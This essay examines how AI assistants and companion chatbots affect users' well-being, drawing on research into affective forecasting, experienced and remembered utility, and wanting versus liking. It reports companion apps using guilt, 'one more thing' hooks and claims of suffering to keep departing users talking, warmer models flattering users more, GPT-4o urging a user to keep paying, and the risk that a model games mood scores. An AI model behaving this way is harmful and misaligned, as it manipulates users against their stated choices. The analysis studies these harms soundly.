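People can also underestimate how much an activity will improve their feelings. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help. In a separate week-long study, the chatbot consistently reduced loneliness, and further work suggested that feeling heard was an important reason.

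A week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts, or what happens if the chatbot starts to replace friends. But people underestimated their relief, whereas the impact bias would lead them to overestimate it. They may have pictured a clumsier chatbot than the one they got. Expectations can also be too high, as when software developers overestimated how much time AI tools would save them. A company therefore can't correct its users' forecasts by scaling them all down. It would have to ask people what they expect and later how they felt, separately for different uses, since someone may expect too little from confiding in a chatbot and too much from having it plan a wedding.

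### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

Even people who could forecast their feelings perfectly would not always choose the option they expected to make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. People said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time.

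The choices were hypothetical, and the rate of agreement varied a lot with the scenario and the wording. Still, the departures followed a pattern. Besides their own expected happiness, people gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. A hedonist could call some of these choices mistakes, while a desire theorist would say that people wanted something besides feeling good. A parent who takes a tiring job to pay for a child's education seems a clear example of someone with such a desire.

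A developer who sees only the choice can't tell such a parent from someone who wrongly expects the money to make her happy. Asking each of them which option she expects to feel better would distinguish them. Someone who expects to be happier in the better-paid job could change her mind after seeing evidence about how such jobs feel, so an assistant helps her by offering it. The parent already expects to be less happy and wants the job anyway, so she would learn nothing new from that evidence, and an assistant trained to steer her towards the happier option would override her reasons.

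## Experienced utility: how people feel as things happen

The parent's choice of the tiring job does not show how the job feels from day to day, and her forecast could be wrong. To find out, someone would have to ask her repeatedly how she feels while she has the job, and then combine her answers. The formal theory of experienced utility sets out when adding up the answers makes sense.

### From moments to a total

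In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would plot a person's level of pleasure over a period of time. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's total happiness in that period. Kahneman and colleagues worked out the conditions under which that area is the right measure.

They call the curve a utility profile. It consists of a level of instant utility, u(t), for each moment t. For an episode that lasts T minutes, total utility is

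U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

The function v rescales the ratings and keeps zero at zero. It is needed because someone who rates one pain at −5 and another at −3 has shown which is worse but not by how much. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) gives an example in which an observer judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, so −5 has to count for twice as much as −3. When the steps on the scale are equal, v is unnecessary and the total is the rating multiplied by the time, so an hour rated +5 each minute is worth 300 units.

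The formula rests on four assumptions, the last of which allows v to drop out:

- Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.
- Adding the same amount of feeling, for the same length of time, to two episodes does not change which is better.

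The order of the moments therefore doesn't matter, only the time spent at each level of feeling. An hour of relief followed by twenty hours of dread has a positive total only if the relief was, on average, more than twenty times as intense as the dread. It also doesn't matter when anyone does the sum, so nothing in the formula corresponds to the β of present bias. The trainee who has an assistant write her report gets 4 − 6 = −2 whether she works it out on the night or a week before.

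### Why the assumptions are contested

The rating of each moment has to include everything in it that matters, such as tiredness left over from the morning or worry about tomorrow, and one number may not be enough for that. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) accepted that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate systems that can be active at once, but thought a single value from bad to good was still useful. Mitrouchev doubts that evidence alone could settle how to compare the taste of chocolate with the sadness of the person eating it. Someone telling a chatbot about a bereavement may feel grief and relief together. A rating of zero would describe neither feeling and would look the same as a rating for boredom.

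Mitrouchev also questions whether order is irrelevant. In his example, John plays football and then has a beer, and rates the game 6 and the beer 7. If he has the beer first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3, because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2. Mitrouchev suggests that the theory may need a condition about how far apart in time two episodes are. But the assumption is about the order of feelings, not events. Swapping the events changed John's feelings, and the sum correctly ranks the afternoon higher when he plays first. The example does rule out giving an activity a fixed score, so a developer can't establish that a joke is worth +3 and then assume it will add 3 anywhere in a conversation.

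A fairer test would keep the feelings the same and change only their order. Suppose one student spends forty frustrating minutes with an AI tutor and then ten happy ones, when the proof finally works. Another student has the ten happy minutes first. On this theory the two sessions are equally good, though many people would prefer the first. The theory can explain part of that preference, because the first student will probably stay pleased after the session, and those later minutes count too. Anyone who still prefers the first session after allowing for this cares about something other than how the moments feel.

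Weighting all times equally is easier to defend. Mitrouchev imagines a man who gives more weight to evenings with his cat than to the mornings when he gets up for work. Mitrouchev contrasts this with Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, and so prefers a very painful operation on Tuesday to a much milder one on Wednesday. A date alone is no reason to discount pain. The cat owner does have a reason to favor evenings, but it is the activity he values, so he is objecting to using feeling as the only measure.

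The neutral point matters whenever episodes differ in length. Suppose a user spends 60 minutes with one version of an assistant, rated +1 throughout, or 20 minutes with another, rated +4. Multiplying rating by minutes gives totals of 60 and 80, so the short session is better. If the true neutral point is one step lower on the scale, the ratings should have been +2 and +5, and the long session is better by 120 to 100. Kahneman and colleagues defend a stable zero by comparing feelings with temperature. If a person puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though the temperature that produces it has changed.

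Mitrouchev doubts that this holds when a person's life changes a lot, for instance when someone becomes rich enough to eat caviar and starts rating tuna lower. If tuna really gives her less pleasure, the theory has no problem. If she feels the same pleasure but has raised her standard for a 5, the measurement is wrong. Her ratings would be identical in both cases. Similarly, a year of talking to an endlessly patient chatbot might lower someone's ratings of conversations with people, and it would be hard to tell whether she enjoyed them less or was rating them more strictly.

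A developer who averages ratings from many users also has to assume that a 5 means roughly the same thing to each of them. Randomly assigning people to versions of an assistant removes much of this problem, since generous raters are spread across the groups. The average still gives more weight to people who use the ends of the scale.

### Catching the feeling

The most direct way to measure experienced utility is experience sampling, also known as ecological momentary assessment. Researchers message participants on their phones at random times to ask how they feel right now. Participants don't have to remember how they felt, and the random timing makes their answers a fair sample of waking life as long as they respond.

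People often don't answer the prompts that momentary assessment studies send them. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries answered 63 per cent of prompts over nine days, and fewer at weekends than on weekdays. Missed prompts also follow patterns. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used data on 592 people and their circumstances to predict which prompts they would answer. *Restoration in Its Natural Context* points out that people may dismiss a prompt because they are driving or short of time. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* raises a more serious worry, that people at risk of suicide may miss prompts when they feel worst.

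*Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* found that, among 169 participants, those with more symptoms of anxiety or depression answered prompts as often as the rest, and that the prompts did not measurably change how long people spent on their phones. The first result compares different people, however, so the same person might still ignore more prompts on her worst evenings.

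Random prompts also miss short events. With seven prompts spread over 16 waking hours, the chance that one falls within a ten-minute chat is about 7 per cent. If someone has one such chat a day, a nine-day study has about an even chance of missing them all. A developer could send a prompt after every chat instead, but would have a sample of chats rather than of the user's life.

The day reconstruction method covers the whole day but relies somewhat on memory. Kahneman and four co-authors (2004) tested it on 909 employed American women in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*. Each woman divided the previous day into episodes and noted when each began and ended. For each episode, she recorded what she was doing and with whom, and rated twelve feelings from 0 to 6. The women listed an average of 14 episodes, each lasting about an hour. Their ratings of tiredness followed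 the same daily pattern found with experience sampling, with a low point around midday. People would be unlikely to produce this pattern by guessing.

Asking about particular episodes also corrected some general beliefs. When earlier surveys asked people which activities they enjoyed, time with their children ranked highest. In the reconstructed days, looking after children ranked only a little above housework. Kahneman's explanation is that people answer the general question from a belief ("I enjoy my kids") and the specific one from what happened last night. *Enabling Older Adults to Provide High-quality Activity Labels* notes that the method still leaves some recall bias. It would also usually miss five minutes with a chatbot in the middle of a working morning, because people would include them in an episode called "work".

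Chatbot researchers often ask for a mood rating before and after each session. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, did this with 19 people who used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. Across 1,093 sessions, people felt more positive after guided conversations than before them, and calmer if they had started out anxious. Because all 19 used the companion, it is unclear how much of the improvement it caused. People tend to seek support when they feel unusually bad, and such moods tend to lift anyway. Ratings before and after a session also don't record how the user felt during it, so an upsetting twenty minutes would not show if the user had recovered by the end.

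The easiest method is to have a language model infer feelings from the transcript, which requires nothing from the user. In the same study, the companion's estimates came closer to people's own ratings of how pleasant they felt than of how agitated they were. Whether people felt understood had little to do with how accurate the estimates were, so feeling understood is poor evidence that the assistant has read a user's mood correctly. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, relied on people's own reports, partly because text shows emotion only weakly. An assistant trained on estimates inferred from text could also raise its score by getting people to write cheerfully, whether or not they felt cheerful.

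Wearable sensors can record all day, but bodily stress corresponds only weakly to felt stress, as Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *MEM-STRESS*. They gave a stress-support chatbot access to sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring, and instructed it to give priority to the user's own account where that differed from the ring data.

### The hours outside the conversation

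Suppose someone chats with an assistant for an hour and feels +5 every minute. A perfect measurement of the session would total 300 units. Without the assistant, she would have spent the hour with a friend at +7, for a total of 420, so the assistant left her 120 units worse off even though she enjoyed the whole chat. If she would otherwise have sat alone at +3, the same chat left her 120 units better off. Measuring her mood during the session can't distinguish these two cases.

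In the 2004 survey, the women's positive feelings, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 4.36 with friends, 3.81 while using a computer, e-mail or the internet, and 3.41 alone. An hour online would therefore lower the total by about 33 units if it replaced an hour with friends, and raise it by about 24 if it replaced an hour alone. These averages are from before chatbots, and they include how "warm" and "friendly" each woman felt, which raises the scores for time with other people. Even so, what a chat replaces can matter as much as how pleasant the chat is.

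The consequences of a chat can matter far more. The woman who sent her resignation letter had an hour of relief. If her mood during that hour was eight points above usual, she gained 480 units. If she then spent seven months unemployed, and this lowered her mood by an average of only a tenth of a point over 16 waking hours a day, she lost about 20,000 units.

For most users the arithmetic is similar, because they spend little of the day with an assistant. Someone who uses one for 20 minutes a day spends about 2 per cent of her waking time with it. If she feels a whole point better during those minutes, a drop of just over 0.02 points during the rest of the day cancels the gain. People mostly ask for help with things that happen later, such as a meeting or a difficult phone call, so a change of that size is easy to imagine. Heavy users of companion chatbots are an exception, because someone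 who talks to one for four hours a day spends a quarter of her waking time in those conversations.

The theory gives no reason to stop counting experienced utility when the chat ends. Kahneman and colleagues allow an outcome to consist of several separate episodes, such as a safari in Kenya and later evenings spent showing slides to friends. Developers stop at the end of the chat because they have no later data. The longer-term evidence that exists is less encouraging than the ratings after each session. Quan and colleagues cite an analysis of 32 randomised trials of chatbot support, which found that it relieved depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so a lasting benefit remains possible.

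A developer could measure total experienced utility without tracing the effects of individual replies by randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant. For several weeks, it would ask them at random moments how they felt, whether or not they were using the assistant. The difference between the groups would then include indirect effects, such as losing time with friends or regretting a letter the assistant helped write. If users' average moods vary with a standard deviation of one point, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point requires about 1,600 people in each group. A company with millions of users could manage that, but weeks of waiting would produce only one comparison between two versions, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply. Total experienced utility is therefore better suited to checking a finished assistant than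 to training one.

### Is feeling good enough?

Total utility has advantages as a target. It includes the minor irritations and small comforts that people wouldn't mention in a survey a month later, and it counts a miserable hour in full even if the hour ended well. Because it is measured separately from people's choices, it can also show whether those choices turned out well. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, considered it as a basis for public policy because measuring experience directly might avoid the errors people make in forecasting it.

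For many decisions, experienced utility may have only a modest advantage over choice. Mitrouchev cites a 2017 comparison of British households' choices with their reported well-being, in which most people chose in line with their well-being. He also reports that Kahneman himself had concluded by 2018 that people mainly want to be satisfied with their lives rather than to enjoy each moment.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Their total utility could be as high as anyone wished, but Nozick thought they had good reasons to refuse. He argued that people want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a man-made world. Hedonists can reply that people refuse because they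 distrust the machine or dislike giving up the life they know, and mistake this reluctance for a judgment about value.

An AI assistant can raise the same question. Suppose an assistant tells a man for years that his clumsy poems are superb. He is delighted, never shows them to anyone else, and dies believing it. Measured by total utility, the assistant has served him well. In practice he would probably have sent the poems to an editor and been humiliated, which would have lowered the total, so a hedonist usually has reason to oppose flattery too. The two views differ when the user never finds out the truth, or doesn't want to. A companion chatbot that professes love may be such a case.

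Unpleasant effort is a more everyday difficulty. Much of it leads to better feelings later, which the sum already includes in full, but some of it never does. A woman who nurses her dying father at home may feel worse for months than if he had gone into a hospice. She may expect this and still think nursing him is the right thing to do.

Another part of the problem is which feelings researchers count. In the 2004 survey, the women's positive feelings were lower at work (3.62) than in front of the television (4.19), based on the average of how happy they felt, how friendly they felt and how much they were enjoying themselves. But they felt more competent at work (4.45) than in front of the television (3.95). If competence gets as much weight as the other three feelings together, work and television score almost the same, at 4.04 and 4.07.

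## Wanting without liking in the use of companion chatbots

People mostly return to things that make them feel good, but they can also keep wanting something after their enjoyment of it has faded. Someone may therefore keep opening a companion chatbot, one used mainly for company, friendship or romance, that she no longer much enjoys. Her visits would look the same in the developer's logs as those of someone who loves it.

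### Separate systems for seeking and enjoying

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge call the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". They keep the quotation marks because their "wanting" is narrower than the everyday word. Ordinary wanting has a goal the person could state, such as passing an exam, whereas "wanting" is an urge triggered by a cue such as the smell of chips or a lit-up phone. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that the strength of this urge depends on what the person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of the brain's dopamine systems.

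Dopamine, which scientists long thought of as the brain's pleasure chemical, seems to affect wanting more than pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews experiments in which rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder to get it. Blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. But changing dopamine does not reliably change the signs of pleasure that animals or people show when they get the reward. Pleasure depends more on the brain's own opioids, acting on a few small patches of tissue. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* places one of these patches in the nucleus accumbens, which is also a main target of the dopamine pathways, so the two systems are only partly separate. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the pleasure circuit is smaller and more fragile than the dopamine system,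 which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking. As *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* summarises it, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to the drug and to anything that signals it. The urge can therefore grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that addicts may crave a drug intensely long after they stop enjoying it, even when they recognise the harm. It adds that wanting and liking normally rise and fall together, so any claim that they have separated needs evidence. This brain research concerns food, drugs and gambling, and its findings may not apply to conversation.

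Decision utility can differ from experienced utility for many reasons, and wanting without liking is only one of them. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each open a companion app at eleven at night and wish the next morning that they had gone to sleep. Anna expected a good conversation and had a dull one, so she made a forecasting error. Ben enjoyed his conversation but gave too little weight to how tired he would be, which is present bias. Carla correctly expected a dull conversation but opened the app anyway because her phone lit up. Only Carla shows wanting without liking. Better information might help Anna, and a limit set in advance might help Ben, but Carla would probably gain most from switching off the notifications. A parent who takes a tiring job for her child's sake wants the job only in the everyday sense, because she is pursuing a goal she can state and defend.

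### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wanting and liking separate as people get used to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and social. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user as a person, which the paper calls relationship-seeking behaviour.

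They produced the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. To find the numbers, they used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. They then multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get the five versions. Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of following them. In the researchers' tests, simulated users who asked for a different manner shifted models given written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

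The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate comparison study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

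The table compares people who had the two warm versions with people who had the two cold ones.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
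| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

People felt happier just after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but they soon got used to the warmth, and their mood benefited less as the weeks passed. End-of-week sadness rose by about two points a week on average across all the versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. People also felt less understood over the same period, with the steepest decline among those using the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people came to seek the chatbot's company more while getting less from it.

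Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm version, which had a multiplier of 0.5, and were lower for the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 models released by various companies between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

To look for the pattern in individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the AI) and wanting (their sadness at parting) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2 per cent of people and both fell for 18.1 per cent. For 13.8 per cent, liking rose and wanting fell. For the remaining 23.0 per cent, wanting rose and liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. This last pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one extra person for every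 23 who had a warm version rather than a cold one. The difference was larger, at one extra person for every 11, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

### Was it wanting?

Sadness at parting is an imprecise measure of wanting. People are often sad at the end of a good holiday because they liked it, and many have no urge to book another. The study measured sadness by how much participants agreed with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good. If the sadness reflected an urge to use the chatbot that grew with exposure, it should have risen in the earlier weeks too, so much of the rise may have been a reaction to the coming loss.

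What people do to get something is usually better evidence of wanting, but the trial could not use return visits this way because it paid people £12 an hour to return, with bonuses for completing weeks. It did include one choice that took people extra time. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once for the same pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. On average, the rate did not differ clearly between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two studies, and people may simply feel ruder leaving without a word after a month.

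The 23 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, however slightly, so random variation in the ratings would put some people in every group. In total, wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both. The actual share was 23 per cent, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they normally do.

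Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the warm and cold versions, because random variation should affect both groups alike. But one in 23 is only about four percentage points, and the difference was barely significant in a one-sided test. Kirk and colleagues call the figure a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, although the outcome is a pair of trends and nobody observed harm in these people. The comparison is also with a chatbot deliberately made colder than the original model, so the figure does not show how many people an ordinary assistant puts at risk.

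Liking for the warm versions also fell less than their shrinking advantage over the cold versions suggests. Ratings of the warm versions dropped by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from higher ratings of the cold versions. People still found the warm versions more engaging in the twentieth session, so their greater interest in future AI companionship could come partly from having enjoyed it.

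The warm versions probably also flattered people more. In a separate benchmark test, which used a wider range of multipliers than the trial, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. People who seem attached to a chatbot's friendly manner may partly be attached to being agreed with.

The study provides stronger evidence about ratings. A developer who compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated the warm versions' advantage in engagement a month later by nearly three times. Waiting a month would have reduced the reward for warmth, but people still found the warm versions more engaging. The later ratings also would not have shown that four weeks of warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

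### What companion apps say when people leave

A person who says goodbye has just made a deliberate decision to stop, so anything that keeps her talking works against her stated choice. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens at that moment. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On three services, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations included a farewell, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations.

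They then tested six popular apps. On each app, a language model posing as a user held 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The audit does not show that anyone designed these lines. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular ready-made characters, some of which may have been written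 to be possessive.

In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie's reply varied at random, and participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
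| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. After the "one more thing" reply, people stayed mainly because they were curious. The other replies made some people angry, and angry people sent more messages without staying longer. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were polite about it. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

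A follow-up with 1,160 people focused on the "one more thing" reply. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. But participants rated whether continuing would be fun, which measures predicted utility, so they may have enjoyed the extra minute and a half more than they expected.

The experiment was also artificial because the researchers told people when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving for a reason of their own, such as catching a train. Some of the replies called for an answer while the polite goodbye did not, so part of the difference may reflect people's habit of answering when spoken to.

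Of the motives that De Freitas and colleagues found, curiosity is the closest to wanting, because a cue triggered it and enjoyment did not explain it. Politeness and anger are different, because people acting on them were mostly trying to leave. A developer who measures success by counting messages would include all of these users' messages, even the ones telling the chatbot to stop. Complaints would reveal only the cruder tactics. When 1,137 other people read these exchanges, a reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user raised their intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 points out of 100. The "one more thing" reply, which had extended conversations the most, did not raise it.

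### The protests over GPT-4o

People who protested to keep a chatbot are a harder case, because they said they liked it very much. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the protests resumed and grew larger.

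Many of the protesters described losing someone. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named their companion and did not accept the new model as the same person: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote, "He brings me comfort and calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". A Chinese user quoted in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* preferred GPT-4o to people and sometimes saw fatigue in their eyes: "They need to sleep, work, have their own lives."

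Others gave reasons that would apply to any tool. A person who ran a creative business told OpenAI that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business". Some found GPT-5 worse at reasoning, and one objected on principle, saying "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 per cent did both. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a language model. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement.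 A post could count under two headings, and most of the posts that gave a reason did.

These figures describe only the people who posted. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who had grown bored with GPT-4o had no reason to join in. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. That figure probably understates demand, since people had to pay for the model and select it, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

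*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on attachment research to interpret the protests as grief rather than a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Something similar happened to a Chinese woman who held a funeral for GPT-4o, her "digital husband". Sixth Tone reported that she had meant to cancel her subscription after its withdrawal, but GPT-4o asked her to think of its successor as their child, and she subscribed to the new model. Her payment would normally count as evidence of what she wanted, but in this case the product had helped to make her want it.

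However, users' grief at losing GPT-4o does not show that they were wrong to value it, just as a widow's grief does not show that she was wrong to value her husband. The protesters also had better information than most people who rate chatbots, since they had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement. Paying users had about six months between the restoration and the final withdrawal to change their minds. Those who still preferred GPT-4o had a stable preference, and many could explain it. Unlike an addict who wishes he could stop, some defended the attachment itself. "The Human-AI connection is not a bug," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes.

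The protests therefore look like a mixture of attachment and considered preference, and they offer little evidence of wanting without liking. Neither the stability of the preference nor the intensity of the grief proves that the preference was good for users. A dependency would also be stable, and the grief reflects the difference between having the model and losing it, while the model's benefit depends on the difference between having it and never having had it. Someone who stopped calling her friends after she found GPT-4o might be devastated to lose it even though she would have been better off never using it. Losing the model still lowered users' experienced utility, and whoever withdraws a model causes that drop, however the attachment arose.

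### Benefit, harm and compulsive use

Some protesters credited GPT-4o with saving their lives. But eight lawsuits alleged that its excessive affirmation had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). Both kinds of claim could be true of different people, and neither shows how common such cases are.

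Studies of ordinary users have found smaller effects, several of them beneficial. Companion chatbots reduced loneliness in De Freitas's earlier experiments, and Wu cites interviews with 18 users of the companion app Replika, which found that such relationships could be rewarding and improve people's sense of well-being. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth caused no measurable harm, but people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people in the single-session study, so the researchers suspect that a missed benefit is more likely than direct harm.

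That result applies to light use. Twenty conversations of at most ten minutes come to less than three and a half hours in a month, and some people spend that long with a companion in an evening. The trial had no randomly assigned group that went without AI for the month, so it could have missed a benefit or harm common to all five versions. In the survey before the trial, 4 per cent of participants said they used AI every day for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Compulsive use is most likely in a group like that, and an average over all participants could easily hide it.

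The trial could not detect compulsive use directly, because the researchers fixed the schedule. The usual signs of compulsive use are that people try to cut down and fail, or carry on even when it harms their sleep, work or friendships. A developer could look for failed attempts to cut down by letting companion users set daily limits in advance, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media, and could ask users at random moments how much they are enjoying the conversation. There is little cause for concern if a user enjoys it and doesn't want a limit, but setting a limit, overriding it most nights and reporting no pleasure while doing so would be much better evidence of wanting without liking than sadness on a Friday.

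## Remembered utility: how people judge a conversation afterwards

Asking people how they feel at random moments takes effort and annoys some of them. Asking for one rating after a conversation is easier, but the user then has to answer from memory. Her rating measures remembered utility, and experiments since the early 1990s have shown that people can remember one episode as better than another even though they felt worse during it.

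### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, while the researchers secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Students rated their discomfort throughout on a meter from 0 to 14. Their ratings were about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 points in the extra 30 seconds, so the end of the long trial was milder but still unpleasant.

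The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although the short one would have meant less pain. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the preference did not depend on rating the pain as it happened.

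Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients in 1996. They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the total amount of pain. These ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the pain at its worst and at the end, as Kahneman and colleagues describe in their 1997 paper. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, yet the correlation between duration and remembered pain was only 0.03. The doctors seem to have judged in the same way, because their views on whether a patient had needed more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure took.

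These studies illustrate two findings. The peak-end rule is that people's memory of an episode follows the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. Duration neglect means that the episode's length has little effect on how they remember it.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors could use the peak-end rule to improve patients' memories. For a random half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. This group later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the rest.

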